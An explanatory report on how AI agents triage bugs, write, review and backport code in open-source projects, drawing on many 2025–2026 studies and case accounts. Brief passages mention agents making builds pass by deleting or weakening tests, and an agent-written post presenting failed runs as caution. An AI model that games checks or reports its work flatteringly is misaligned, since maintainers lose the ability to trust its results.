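Few projects have gone as far as Astro, but more maintainers are using AI to answer bug reports. *Copilot or Culprit?* (Liu, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) studied 120,918 reports filed with 101 open-source projects between January 2024 and September 2026. It counted a maintainer's reply as involving AI if an AI bot wrote it or the maintainer acknowledged using AI. The share of such replies rose from 0.07% in 2024 to 0.31% in 2025 and 3.40% in the first nine months of 2026.

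The true figure is probably higher, since people can use AI without mentioning it. However, the study defined maintainers broadly enough to include contributors with no formal authority. Bots wrote about two thirds of the AI-involved replies. The number of projects with at least one such reply grew from 14 in 2024 to 69 in 2026, but five projects accounted for 63.6% of the 2026 replies. A few teams could therefore produce much of the increase in replies by installing a bot.

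Maintainers and their bots used AI mostly to investigate reports. Validation (reading the code or trying to reproduce the bug) made up 55.92% of the actions in AI-involved replies, suggesting or checking fixes 31.98%, and triage 12.10%. The triage figure may understate how often maintainers use AI to sort reports, because the study counted only requests for information and checks for duplicates as triage, and an agent that adds a label without commenting leaves no reply to count.

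AI played a part in just 0.65% of the maintainers' requests for information. Liu and colleagues suggest that AI is more useful for examining available evidence than for getting missing details from the reporter. An agent can search the whole code base for a bug's cause, but if the bug depends on an unusual setting on the reporter's computer, the agent has to ask the reporter about it.

The study also found that maintainers rejected 23.53% of the explicitly AI-generated reproducers (tests or small programs meant to trigger a bug) that came with reports, compared with 5.14% of the others. The first figure represents only eight rejections out of 34, so although the gap is unlikely to be due to chance, its true size is very uncertain.

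This result is stronger evidence about people who send reports to a project than about agents that maintainers run. Liu and colleagues suspect that reporters often tell the AI too little about how the software was running, so it has to guess. An agent like Astro's can run the reproduction against the actual code before reporting its findings.

The share of reports involving AI rose from 0.7% in 2024 to 8.3% in the third quarter of 2026. These reports were more complete than others from the same project and period, but maintainers did not confirm them significantly more often. Reports were more likely to be valid when AI had helped reproduce or test the bug, while using AI to write the report made no clear difference.

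A report of a real bug can also explain it incorrectly. About a third of the technical claims and a third of the proposed fixes were rejected or corrected across all the reports that maintainers confirmed, including those that didn't involve AI. This supports Astro's practice of reproducing the failure before diagnosing it. An agent that starts from the reporter's explanation may spend its whole run improving a fix for the wrong problem.

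The study's classifications also came from a language model. A second model repeated the work, and three people settled the cases where the two disagreed. That process should catch many mistakes, but not those that both models made.

### Closing what has gone quiet

Projects were clearing backlogs long before they had agents. In June 2016 DefinitelyTyped, a shared collection of files that describe JavaScript libraries, declared "bankruptcy" and closed every unresolved pull request from before May of that year. Stale bot, a rule-based bot released in 2017, made such closures routine. It labels an issue or pull request after a set period without activity, posts a warning and closes it if nobody responds.

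Stale bot ignores the content of a report, so it treats a bug that nobody has had time to fix the same as one that disappeared two versions ago. Supporters value it for helping maintainers concentrate on active work. Critics complain that people refile the same issues, which scatters the information and frustrates everyone.

*Understanding the Helpfulness of Stale Bot for Pull-based Development* (Khatoonabadi, Costa and colleagues, 2023) compares 20 large projects in the year before and the year after each adopted the bot. The projects closed more pull requests in the first few months, then fewer later. They also gave first reviews sooner to pull requests that they eventually merged. But the number of active contributors fell considerably, and the bot acted more often on submissions from novices.

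The study compared each project with its own earlier trend, so something else that changed at the same time may explain part of the fall. It also covered only pull requests. An earlier study of 765 projects, which Khatoonabadi and colleagues cite, found that most projects using Stale bot apply it to issues as well. Closing by date may suit issues even less, because a clear description of a bug stays useful until somebody fixes the bug, while the code in an old pull request gradually stops fitting the rest of the project.

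A language model could find out why an issue has gone quiet before any action is taken. *Why Do Pull Requests Go Silent?* proposes this for pull requests, with a bot that would remind the author if tests were failing, or ask a maintainer for a decision if it was unclear whether the project wanted the feature. For issues, an agent could ask the reporter to try the latest version, or tell the maintainers that the reporter answered their question six months ago and is still waiting.

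### What an issue count hides

The number of open issues falls by one whether maintainers fix a bug, mark a report as a duplicate, decide that a request is outside the project's scope or let a bot close an issue for inactivity. When closing issues takes little effort, a falling count is poor evidence that the software is getting better. It may only show that requests are being rejected, or reports closed without a reply, more quickly than before.

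Liu and colleagues examined reports of bugs that AI had discovered. Projects closed 160 of these reports within 90 days. In 96 of those cases, nobody had clearly established whether the bug was real, and 71 of the 96 reports had received no comments. Some of the bugs may well have been imaginary, but all the closed reports are counted as dealt with.

Counting reopened issues is a weak way to check whether issues were closed correctly. After the maintainers of the web framework Next.js closed 1,459 issues, people had 14 days to ask for a reversal, and only three were reopened. The maintainers may have been right about nearly all of them, but anyone who had stopped using the software or missed the notification would not have objected to a mistaken closure.

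To check whether its triage agent is working, a project could count how many closed issues led to a merged fix, how many fixes the reporter confirmed, and how many later reports describe a bug whose issue the agent had already closed. Astro's label for verified fixes would make confirmed fixes easy to count. Maintainers could also reread a random sample of closed issues. They have more reason to do this with an agent than with Stale bot, because an agent can wrongly close an issue and still give a specific, believable reason, whereas Stale bot's standard message makes it obvious that nobody looked at the bug.

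## Pull requests: writing, reviewing and merging changes

The fix for a bug confirmed in triage usually reaches the code through a pull request. This involves writing the change, judging whether it is correct and wanted, and merging it. A developer working alone can do all three, but in CPython anyone may write a fix and only a core developer may merge it.

In June 2026, GitHub reported that AI agents were opening more than 17 million pull requests a month, according to *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (Treude and Baltes, 2026). The figure does not separate maintainers' own agents from those of outsiders. Agents also review changes, though people can usually ignore their comments, and people still mostly decide what to merge.

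| Set-up | Who writes | Who judges | Who merges |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPython's backports | Miss Islington, a rule-based bot | A core developer | The bot, once a core developer has approved |
| GitHub Agentic Workflows | An agent | A person | A person |
| Vercel's AI SDK | An agent | A second agent, then a person | A person |
| A developer using a coding assistant on their own project | The assistant, at the developer's request | The developer | The developer |

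CPython's backports show that the mechanical step of merging is easy to automate, but maintainers still decide whether to merge a change. Few people are publicly asking them to give up that decision. Treude and Baltes collected 50 announcements, policies and essays about how coding agents are changing pull requests. Of the 44 that took a position, only one favored eliminating both pull requests and human review, even though 22 of the 50 came from companies that sell tools or services for developers.

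### Repairnator and its invented author

Bots were sending bug fixes to software projects before language models could write useful code. Repairnator, a research bot that Martin Monperrus and colleagues built in the late 2010s, monitored the CI results of open-source Java projects. When a project's tests failed, the bot reproduced the failure and searched for a small edit that would make the tests pass.

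In 2018 the team submitted its patches under the name Luc Esape, an invented developer with his own GitHub profile. It expected people to judge a patch more harshly if they knew a machine had written it. Maintainers accepted five patches in the first half of that year, and the team then revealed that the author was a bot. At one project, Eclipse Ditto, a developer replied that the project could only accept pull requests from people who had signed the Eclipse Foundation's contributor agreement, which a bot cannot sign.

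The disguise made the test of the patches fairer, but maintainers spent time on an experiment they had not agreed to join. Five accepted patches are too few to show how reliable the bot was. Eclipse Ditto's reply raised a problem that better code does not solve, which is that a project may also need a person who can take legal responsibility for a contribution.

### One feature request at Vercel

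Unlike Repairnator's operators, who were outsiders, Vercel runs agents on a project it maintains itself, the AI SDK. Vercel sells cloud services for web applications, and the AI SDK is its open-source toolkit for connecting applications to language models. The agents work under an account openly named `ai-sdk-factory`. By late June 2026 the project had more than 1,000 open issues and almost 800 open pull requests.

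*Building a software factory for AI SDK* (Grammel and Dodds, 2026) describes how the AI SDK team built a separate agent for each task, starting with one that only classified issues. Each agent runs in a sandbox with only the secrets its task needs, and a person on the team has to approve every merge.

On 24 July, in issue #17898, a user asked for a way to block chosen websites when an application uses OpenAI's web search. The first agent labelled the issue a feature request, with high confidence, and gave its reasons in a comment.

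An analysis agent then checked whether the feature was missing. It wrote a probe, a short program that looked for a blocked-domains setting in the SDK and failed because there wasn't one. Next, it wrote a specification in which the SDK would accept an optional list called `blockedDomains` and pass it to a matching field in OpenAI's service. The agent also confirmed that the addition suited the SDK's design and would not break existing programs, and identified which documentation would need to change.

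Another agent wrote the code and opened pull request #18033. It tested the feature by running a real OpenAI search with wikipedia.org blocked, and confirmed that the search could not reach the site. A review agent judged the feature fully implemented, with no performance risk and a low risk of side effects or breaking older programs, and approved it. Lars Grammel, who co-wrote Vercel's account, read the agents' evidence, reviewed the code and merged it.

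After the merge, an agent opened two more pull requests to backport the feature to versions 6 and 5 of the SDK. The version 5 copy conflicted with the older code. Vercel's agent labelled the conflicted copy, worked out a fix, tested it and submitted it 17 minutes later, whereas Miss Islington would have left the conflict to a person. Grammel reviewed and merged both backports.

The probe is useful because it replaces a model's opinion about the code with a result that anyone can check, but it proves only that the feature is missing, not that the project should add it. That was easy to decide in this case because OpenAI already offered the setting, and passing such settings along is much of what the SDK is for. A request that would take the SDK in a new direction could go through the same steps and produce equally clear evidence without anyone having decided whether the feature belonged in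 the project.

In the sequence Grammel and Dodds describe, the agents wrote the code before a maintainer had agreed to the idea. When a human contributor works in that order, they can waste a weekend on an unwanted feature, and the maintainer can find it awkward to refuse. An agent's unwanted pull request wastes some computing and the time a maintainer spends reading it. Maintainers may therefore find it easier to say no, provided they still ask whether they want the feature when they see a finished version.

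Vercel tries to match the depth of human review to the risk of the change. Reviewers glance at documentation corrections, check routine changes for a particular model provider more carefully, and examine any new public interface in depth. The team also records how each run ends, using the result "manual" for work it has deliberately kept for people. Vercel expects this division of work to change, and Grammel and Dodds treat each manual case as a reason to ask whether the agents have improved enough to take over.

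### Vercel's results after four weeks

Grammel and Dodds published their results on 12 August 2026, just over four weeks after the system went into production. Its agents were writing 25% to 35% of the pull requests that the team merged each week. They also wrote more than half of the weekly merges to version 6. Most of these were changes that the maintainers used to skip because resolving the conflicts wasn't worth their time, so users of this older version now get fixes they would otherwise have missed.

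The agents closed more than 75% of the issues that the project closed in July. The number of open issues fell by 178, or about 17%, from a peak of 1,022 in late June to 844 in early August, and the number of open bugs fell by roughly 25%. More than 100 new issues were arriving every month, so the project must have closed many more than 178. Part of the drop may have come before the system was in full production.

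These results, like Astro's falling count, do not show how many of the closed issues led to a fix. Grammel and Dodds also give no later figure for the backlog of almost 800 pull requests. That figure matters because reviewing pull requests takes more human time than closing issues.

Vercel has a commercial interest in these claims, because the system uses the company's own products for running code, queuing tasks, storing files and isolating agents, and the post ends by inviting readers to deploy a smaller version. But the agents work in public, so anyone can check the figures by looking up every pull request they have written. An independent count of how many of those changes the team later reverted or repaired would be more useful than a longer list of merges.

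### Agents' pull requests across many projects

Researchers have studied far larger sets of pull requests from agents. Unlike at Vercel, in most of these cases a developer gave a coding agent a task and then submitted the result. The developer might be a maintainer or an outsider. None of the four studies below reports results for repository agents separately.

*On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe, Li and colleagues, 2025) is the most careful comparison with human work, though also the smallest. It matched 567 pull requests that developers created with Claude Code between February and April 2025, across 157 projects, with 567 that the same people submitted to the same projects without it. Projects merged 83.8% of the Claude Code pull requests and 91.0% of the others. Because the same people submitted both sets, the difference is unlikely to come from Claude Code's users being less experienced.

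Developers used Claude Code more often for tests, documentation and tidying up existing code than they did in the pull requests they wrote themselves. Its pull requests typically added 48 lines, compared with 24 for the human ones, and had descriptions of 355 words instead of 56. A little over half of the merged pull requests in each group were accepted without further commits. When people revised Claude Code's work, they were most often fixing bugs.

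Half of the merged Claude Code pull requests took 1.23 hours or less to merge. That is much faster than in CPython, where a contributor should wait a month before sending a reminder. Many of these developers could probably merge their own work or had a colleague ready to do it.

A larger study, *Early Adoption of Agentic Coding Tools by GitHub Projects* (Raida, 2026), points the same way. It covers 25,264 pull requests that Copilot, Codex and Claude Code produced between May and July 2025 in 2,361 projects with at least 100 stars, GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks. In 78.9% of cases, one developer both reviewed the agent's code and added commits to it. (The count given for this group, 19,488, is 77.1% of the total, but the difference is too small to affect the conclusion.) In another 9.8%, one person reviewed the code without changing it. Even in large projects, most of the agents' pull requests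 involved only one person.

Heavy use of agents was rare. The median project had only one or two agent pull requests in the three months. Projects with up to five contributors averaged 50.2, but a few extremely active ones raised that average. Raida told Help Net Security, for *Small teams are the heaviest users of AI coding agents*, that when she looked at the small projects with more than 30 agent pull requests, most of the work still went through a single reviewer.

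Experience makes some difference to how carefully people check an agent's work. *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (Cynthia, Das and Roy, 2026) compared core developers, the fifth of the sample most active in a project, with less active peripheral developers. It covered 9,427 pull requests from four agents, up to the start of August 2025. Both groups had acceptance rates of about 72% to 73%, but peripheral developers merged 19.1% of the agents' work without running any CI checks, compared with 11.2% for core developers. Core developers also left more comments when they reviewed an agent's code.

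*On Autopilot?* (Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues, 2026) compared agents' pull requests with 174,567 human ones from the same projects and period. Of the merged pull requests that people had written with an agent and submitted themselves, 79.0% had received neither a comment nor a review from anyone else, compared with 19.8% of those written without an agent.

The work that received the least attention came from people who owned none of the project's existing code. Projects merged 84.8% of their agent-assisted pull requests, in about four hours on average, compared with about 73% for people who did own code. Among pull requests written without agents, owners of a lot of code did better than newcomers.

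It would be surprising if maintainers approved AI-written code from strangers faster than from colleagues. Gao and colleagues suggest that newcomers may be using agents for easy tasks. Some of the apparent newcomers may also not have been new. The study did not link accounts belonging to the same person. It also determined who owned code just before each project's first agent-assisted pull request, so a developer who used an agent from their first contribution would still count as a newcomer months later.

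By contrast, projects merged only 55.3% of the pull requests that agents opened from their own bot accounts, and people commented on nearly all of them. Some of those comments may have been instructions to the agent. This difference could explain why *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that agents' pull requests drew more comments than people's, while *On Autopilot?* found the opposite. The result depends on how many of the pull requests studied came from bot accounts.

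### Why a merge rate says little about quality

Suppose a developer asks an agent for ten changes, reads the results, discards six, and opens and merges pull requests for the other four. Her merge rate is 100%, although she accepted only four of the agent's ten changes. The six she discarded never appear on GitHub, so no study of pull requests can count them.

This is close to how people were using agents in 2025. Of the 6,819 merged pull requests that Cynthia and colleagues studied, 6,337 (93%) had been merged by the developer who gave the agent its task. Such a merge means that the developer was satisfied with work they had requested. They may have been right, but the figure reflects only their own judgement, whereas a maintainer who accepts a stranger's pull request adds a second one.

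According to figures that Raida gave to Help Net Security, projects merged 81.2% of the pull requests that one person handled and 80.3% of those that several people handled. These similar rates do not show that a second reviewer is useless. Single reviewers mostly handled new features, while groups more often worked on bug fixes, so the two rates cover different kinds of work. A second reviewer might also improve a change that the project would have merged anyway, which would not affect the merge rate.

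Accepted code doesn't always reach users either, because developers can merge a change into an experimental branch instead of the main one. In Cynthia and colleagues' study, 85.8% of accepted pull requests went into the main branch for core developers and 77.8% for peripheral ones. None of these rates covers what happened afterwards, such as how often someone had to undo the change or rewrite the code.

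Rejections are just as hard to interpret. Watanabe and colleagues looked at the 92 Claude Code pull requests that projects rejected, and 59 had no written reason. Five existed only to run automatic checks, and in 11 cases the developers had chosen another solution. Only one person explicitly cited a lack of confidence in AI-written code.

Also, a lack of comments on a pull request doesn't show that nobody reviewed it. Treude and Baltes point out that developers increasingly review changes inside their conversation with an agent, which leaves no comments on the pull request. Zed, which makes a code editor, builds its tool Delta this way and has turned off pull requests in Delta's repository. So the 79% in *On Autopilot?* means that nobody left a public trace of an outside review, and some of those developers may have read every line of their changes before submitting them.

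The figures are also old by the standards of AI. Gao et al. and Raida both used a collection of 33,596 pull requests, of which OpenAI's Codex wrote 21,799 and Claude Code only 459, according to *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub* (2026). The results therefore depend heavily on how people used one product in its first few months. Newer models probably write better code, but a higher merge rate would not prove it, for the same reasons.

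### How well AI reviewers find bugs

The 2026 evidence on how well newer models review changes is better than the evidence on how well they write them, because researchers can test a reviewer on changes with known faults.

According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), Anthropic's review service uses several agents to examine a pull request in parallel. A further step checks their findings against the code, removes duplicates and ranks the rest by severity. The service then posts comments on the relevant lines. It reads the project's review instructions from the main copy of the code, so a contributor cannot change them in the pull request under review. Automatic reviews skip pull requests from forks, and only someone with write access can request a review in a comment.

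Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, tested AI reviewers on 1,000 past pull requests from 98 open-source projects. Each contained a bug that people later confirmed and fixed. Human reviewers had caught half of the bugs before the merge and missed the rest. The researchers gave each AI reviewer the code as it stood at the time, without mentioning the bug. Three language models then judged whether any of the reviewer's comments identified the problem.

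The best model, Claude Opus 5, found 71.9% of the bugs in its first five comments. Claude Opus 4.6, from about five months earlier, found 47.7%. Opus 5 found 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught and, more impressively, 64.2% of those they had missed in the project's own review.

The human catch rate is 50% only because the researchers chose equal numbers of bugs that people had caught and missed, so Opus 5's 71.9% does not show that it outperforms people. If people catch half the bugs and the model finds 64.2% of the rest, together they catch 82.1% and miss almost one in five.

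A review by Opus 5 cost $2.97 and took about ten minutes on average. At that price, reviewing a backlog of 800 pull requests once would cost around $2,400, which is little for Vercel but a lot for a project run by volunteers.

The AI reviewers did worse on large changes and on bugs that were not visible in the changed lines. On two private repositories at a large company, their results fell by as much as 25.5%. The researchers attribute part of this fall to bugs that required more knowledge of the project. The models also could not have seen the private code in training, whereas they may have seen the later fixes for some of the public bugs. People were better than the AI reviewers at spotting code that would be hard to maintain but worse at spotting the most severe bugs, which is a good case for using both.

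Yang and colleagues did not measure false alarms. Opus 5 made about six comments per review, and the benchmark checked for only one known bug. The remaining comments could have been useful, trivial or wrong, and a maintainer has to read them all to find out.

*OpenCodeReview* (2026) tried to measure this with a different set of pull requests and a list of known problems. With Opus 4.6, only 7% to 8% of Claude Code's comments matched a problem on the list. With the newer Opus 4.8, the figure rose to 16%, but Claude Code found fewer of the problems. The figure for the study's own tool was between 25% and 38%. The tool's builders had an interest in that result, and a comment can be correct without matching a problem on the list. Even so, developers would soon stop reading a reviewer's comments if most of them were irrelevant.

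Developers seem to ignore most AI suggestions. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (Selvanayagam and Ghaleb, 2026) cites earlier studies in which developers accepted only a minority of the suggestions from CodeRabbit, an AI reviewer, and adopted AI suggestions far less often than human ones. Part of the gap may be social, since a program is easier to ignore than a colleague waiting for an answer.

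### When agents review agents

AI agents can review code that other agents wrote. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb identified 2.83 million pull requests from agents between January 2024 and April 2026 and found an AI review on 8.8% of them. Their data cannot show whether a person also reviewed those changes. In most of the AI-reviewed pull requests, the same product wrote and reviewed the code. For example, Copilot reviewed 95.7% of its own pull requests that had an AI review.

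Using the same product to write and review code may weaken the review, because a misunderstanding that led to faulty code could also make that code look correct. Vercel gives its agents separate instructions and context, which should help. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb did not test whether different products catch more bugs in each other's work.

AI reviews can also create work. *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026) gave Copilot five pull requests with none of the defects under study and let coding agents respond to its reviews. Each of the two models tested edited the code in 12 of 15 runs. The experiment was small, and some of the edits may have been harmless. Unlike a person, who can dismiss a pointless comment, an agent told to address the feedback is likely to change something.

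In working projects, AI review seems to save time more reliably than it improves quality. *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) covers 1.02 million reviewed pull requests from 207 projects, up to February 2026. After AI agents were added to the review process, decisions came faster in two of the three groups of projects. In the group that adopted agents most quickly, decision time fell by 4.5 days per thousand lines of code. Decision time did not change significantly in the third group, which had already relied heavily on earlier AI reviewers.

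Zhong and colleagues also report more warning signs of poor review when AI took part. This result is weaker than it sounds because most of the increase came from one sign, which appears when the same reviewer handles at least half of an author's pull requests. Among people, that may mean two friends are approving each other's work, but a bot that reviews everything will trigger it automatically. The study did not measure how many bugs got through.

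*From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026) found that 45.2% of pull requests reviewed only by AI were merged, compared with 68.4% of those reviewed only by people. The gap may be due to maintainers' lack of interest in the changes rather than to the AI reviews. If no maintainer cares enough about a change to look at it, an AI comment may be the only response it gets before somebody closes it.

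*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that agents can now replace human inspection. Part of its evidence is that by late 2025 the best agents could resolve more than 70% of the issues in SWE-bench, a set of real bugs and requests from Python projects. That result measures how well agents write code to solve a problem somebody has already chosen, but a reviewer also has to find faults that no existing test catches. Opus 5's results support the argument much better because they measure that directly.

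They still cover only part of what a reviewer decides. Yang and colleagues deliberately left out the more subjective side of review and tested whether an agent could find a confirmed bug. For issue #17898, someone had to check that the blocked-domains setting worked, and an agent could do most of that. Someone also had to decide that Vercel would offer the setting and support it in three versions of the SDK, and nobody can make that decision from a bug-finding score.

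## Scheduled upkeep: dependencies, documentation, tests and backports

A user requested Vercel's blocked-domains setting, but much of the work on a software project starts without a request. For example, a library that the project uses may have a new version, or the documentation may still describe an option that somebody removed last year. Maintainers tend to put this work off because nobody is waiting for it. An agent can look for it every night if it has a signal that something needs doing and a check that shows when to stop.

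| Task | Signal | Check | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updating a dependency | A new version of a library, or a published vulnerability in the current one | The project builds and passes its tests with the new version | A change in behaviour that no test covers |
| Repairing documentation | A function that the documentation omits or describes wrongly | The text agrees with the code | An accurate page that still confuses its readers |
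| Diagnosing a failed build | A failing CI job | The same job passes | A repair that works by deleting the test |
| Adding tests | Code that no test runs | A new test runs the code and passes | A test that treats a bug as correct behaviour |
| Small clean-ups | A function that nothing calls, or outdated style | The project builds and its tests still pass | Users outside the project who relied on the old code |
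| Choosing backports | A fix for a bug that an older version also has | The fix works on the older version and its tests pass | A new fault that appears only in that version |

Failed builds offer the clearest test of a repair, which is whether the build now passes, but a build can easily pass without the problem being fixed. An unreliable test, for example, may pass on a second run even though nobody has fixed anything. An agent is therefore often most useful for diagnosing the failure, which a person still does at CPython. If the agent also proposes a repair, a reviewer should first check any changes to the tests, because weakening them can also make the build pass.

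Developers already give agents a lot of this work. In the comparison by Watanabe and colleagues, build, CI and general upkeep, including dependency upgrades, made up 20.7% of the Claude Code pull requests and 21.2% of the others. These figures measure only how often developers used the agent for such tasks, though the researchers describe them as human-level performance.

### Dependency bots

Most programs rely on dozens or hundreds of libraries that other people maintain. Greenkeeper, an early rule-based bot for JavaScript projects, watched for new versions and opened pull requests to adopt them. Dependabot, which GitHub owns, and Renovate, an open-source alternative, do the same for many programming languages. These bots don't need a language model, because they can find updates by comparing version numbers, and CI can test each update.

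*Can Automated Pull Requests Encourage Software Developers to Upgrade Out-of-Date Dependencies?* (Mirhosseini and Parnin, 2017) found that projects receiving automated pull requests upgraded about 1.6 times as often as projects without any tool, but developers merged only about a third of Greenkeeper's pull requests. Some feared that an update would break their software, and others were tired of the notifications.

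Projects merge security updates more often. Alfadel and colleagues, in *On the Use of Dependabot Security Pull Requests* (2021), found that JavaScript projects merged about 65% of them. Dependabot closes its own pull request when a newer version replaces the proposed one, so an unmerged update wasn't necessarily rejected. Maintainers can reduce the number of pull requests they review by having a bot combine several updates into one, or by letting it merge minor updates automatically when the tests pass.

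A language model can help developers who fear that an update will break their code, because it can read the release notes. GitHub runs an agent called CLI Version Checker on its own Agentic Workflows project. Every day it checks eight tools and a set of software packages for new versions. When it finds one, it reads the release notes, sorts the changes into categories such as breaking changes and security fixes, and opens a pull request. Otherwise it posts nothing. Of the five runs from September 2026 that GitHub describes, three found no updates and two failed.

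### One JavaScript file a day

The same project has a folder of small JavaScript files that nobody had found time to tidy. An agent named jsweep cleans one file a day. It prioritizes files where a developer has turned off type checking, a safeguard against using the wrong kind of data, and keeps a list of the files it has already handled.

Before jsweep changes anything, a second agent reads the first 80 lines of the file and decides whether a clean-up is worthwhile. If not, the run ends. Otherwise jsweep modernises the code, for example by replacing outdated loops or removing unnecessary error handling. It submits the result as a draft pull request, labelled so that reviewers know what to expect. Drafts that nobody takes up expire after two days so that they don't pile up.

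These limits matter more than the model's skill at tidying code. No user would notice if jsweep stopped, so its pull requests should take very little of a maintainer's time. One merged change moved some duplicated text-cleaning logic into a shared function, which a reviewer can check in minutes. Fifty such changes in one pull request would take far longer to check, and a reviewer might miss a mistake.

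The run of 11 September 2026 ended in under eight minutes without a pull request. In its post, GitHub praises this restraint but infers it from the missing pull request and doesn't quote the second agent's decision. Maintainers need the run's log to tell whether an agent found nothing to do or silently stopped working, since neither produces a pull request.

GitHub also has an agent that removes dead code. A static analyser, an ordinary program that examines code without running it, finds functions that nothing can reach, and the agent removes at most five of them, along with any tests that existed only for those functions. On 6 September it deleted five functions in a change that added 10 lines and removed 34, and a maintainer merged the change within hours. But three of the agent's last five runs failed with what GitHub calls agent-logic errors. The post, which is signed "Copilot", presents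 these failures as a sign of caution but doesn't show that the agent stopped because a deletion looked risky.

PureLock, the test-writing agent, also relies heavily on ordinary software. Before the model starts, a program measures which code the existing tests run, finds functions with no side effects, and ranks them by how poorly the tests cover them. PureLock takes up to three functions a day and skips any it has handled in the last 60 days. One pull request merged in August raised the coverage of one function from 0% to 100% and of another from 64% to 96%. Coverage measures how much of the code the tests run, not whether they expect the right answers. If a function has always returned the wrong answer, an agent that writes tests by reading it may record that answer as correct.

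Automated warnings about documentation are harder to trust. GitHub's Package Specification Librarian compares each package's README file (its introductory page) with the functions the package offers to other code. On 10 September a simple scan wrongly flagged several packages, in some cases because the README described the function under another heading. The agent recognised these false alarms, which a rule-based check would have passed on to a person. It then reported five real problems in an issue and left the rewriting to others. The post claims a "steadily shrinking backlog", but the three audits it cites found six, three and then five problems.

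All these agents work on a repository owned by GitHub, which sells the system and chose which agents to write about. The examples are good evidence that narrow agents can produce small, mergeable changes. But it's hard to tell from them how much time the agents save, because GitHub doesn't report how long its developers spend reading the results or repairing failed runs.

### AUTOSEL and the Linux kernel

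CPython's Miss Islington copies fixes that a core developer has already chosen, and Vercel's backports also consist mostly of copying. The Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most servers and Android phones, has several stable versions that receive fixes long after their release. AUTOSEL, a tool run by the kernel developer Sasha Levin, helps choose those fixes.

Kernel developers can tag a fix as suitable for the stable versions, but they sometimes forget. Corbet (2025), in *Supporting kernel development with large language models*, reports a talk in which Levin described the search for these untagged fixes. Maintainers have to review around 100 patches a day, of which perhaps five or ten are suitable. Version 5.10 alone had received more than 31,000 changes since its release.

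Levin and Julia Lawall presented the original AUTOSEL in 2018. It relied on word statistics and an older kind of neural network. In May 2025 Levin (2025) announced a complete rewrite based on language models from several companies. The new version works in four steps:

1. It turns every past change to the kernel into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together.
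2. For each new change, it finds the past changes most like it and looks at which of those went into stable versions.
3. Several language models examine the change and vote on whether to backport it.
4. If enough of them vote in favour, AUTOSEL refers the change to people, with an explanation, and they decide.

Corbet reports that Levin describes the tool as another stable maintainer who remembers every earlier decision, though this memory helps only to the extent that those decisions were good.

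Developers objected to AUTOSEL before it used language models. In March 2023 Eric Biggers, another kernel developer, argued that the issue was confidence in each selection, since everyone agreed that certainty was impossible (quoted in Levin, *AUTOSEL process*, 2023). Tarreau (*AUTOSEL process*, 2023) quotes a more pessimistic view from the same discussion, that one person reviewing patches from many parts of the kernel could not make the stable versions more reliable, even with better information about each patch. In another message, Levin denied that he was blocking improvements and asked whether people thought he was paid for this work.

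Complaints continued after the rewrite. Jakub Kicinski, who helps maintain the kernel's networking code, replied to Levin's announcement, saying that the latest batch seemed much worse than the one before, with "easily 50% of false positives". He called this a very subjective impression, and nobody in the exchange counted the false positives.

Even if Kicinski was right, AUTOSEL could still be useful to Levin. A list in which half the patches are suitable is much better than the daily stream, in which at most a tenth are. But Kicinski was never going to read the whole stream. He hears about the patches that AUTOSEL picks, so every wrong pick is extra work for him. A tool can therefore save time for the person who runs it while making more work for the people who receive its suggestions.

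Kicinski also asked to see the tool's reasons, which at first only the person running it could read. Levin agreed and began including them in the emails. In July 2025 a kernel developer complained that AUTOSEL had justified a backport with reasons that were clearly wrong and read like an impatient human's. Levin answered that he had not read the explanation and mostly used the model's output as a yes or no. He agreed that the explanation was flawed and promised to label such text as a language model's analysis, but he defended the patch, which fixed a failure when computers with certain AMD graphics chips went to sleep.

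The developer objected to more than the explanation. The patch was short but not simple, and he saw no sign that anyone had tested it with kexec, which starts a new kernel from a running one. He thought such a change should spend longer in the main version before anyone copies it to a stable one. Levin said people review and test the selected patches before they go in. The developer doubted that anyone could review so many carefully.

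Developers can opt out of AUTOSEL's suggestions. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who also maintains the stable versions, offered this to a developer who complained that every patch AUTOSEL had picked from one of their series was pointless. He said that many parts of the kernel are already on the ignore list because their maintainers tag fixes properly, and that AUTOSEL exists for the rest. Levin also added the developer from the July dispute to the list. But the list filters out only patches that a listed developer wrote or signed off, and this developer had done neither for the disputed patch. A maintainer who wants to exclude a whole area of the kernel has to ask for that separately.

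AUTOSEL is a harder case than a dependency bot because tests can't determine whether a backport is worth its risk. It can identify changes that resemble earlier fixes, but someone who knows the code still has to judge whether a change could do harm in an older version without the developers' later work.

### How long agents' code lasts

Researchers have tested whether developers have to rewrite agents' code soon after merging it, as they might if the code were careless. They measured survival, the share of new lines that stay unchanged, and churn, the amount of later change. Most of the code they studied comes from agents used for all sorts of tasks, and researchers haven't measured scheduled upkeep separately.

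In *Investigating Autonomous Agent Contributions in the Wild* (2026), Popescu, Gros and colleagues collected about 112,000 pull requests from June to August 2025. From the merged ones, they took 1,560 commits (recorded sets of changes) by each of five agents and 1,560 by people. They checked each commit after three days, one week and three weeks. At every point, human commits were slightly more likely than any agent's to have kept all their added lines. Agents' commits also had more churn.

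Part of this gap may come from how the code was measured. A commit counts as surviving only if every line it added survives, so a longer commit has more chances to fail. The typical Claude Code pull request in the collection changed 376 lines, compared with about 60 for the typical human one. The churn figure includes any later change to the same files, even to lines the agent didn't write, so an agent that works in files that change often will score badly however good its code is. Popescu and colleagues did not analyse why the code changed.

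*Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) tracked 854,139 lines of code until the end of 2025. The lines came from 2,802 merged pull requests that agents or people had submitted to 215 projects by 1 August that year. The researchers repeated the analysis in 88 ways, varying choices such as whether to count lines or pull requests and whether to compare code across projects or only within them.

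Code from agents that developers supervise closely, mostly GitHub's Copilot, lasted longer than human code in 24 of the 44 analyses and changed sooner in one. The other 19 showed no clear difference. For Devin, an agent to which developers hand over whole tasks, 40 of 44 analyses showed no clear difference. Devin's results also depended on whether code was counted by line or by pull request. A single pull request contained 41.7% of Devin's lines, and few of those changed, so Devin looked much better when counted by line.

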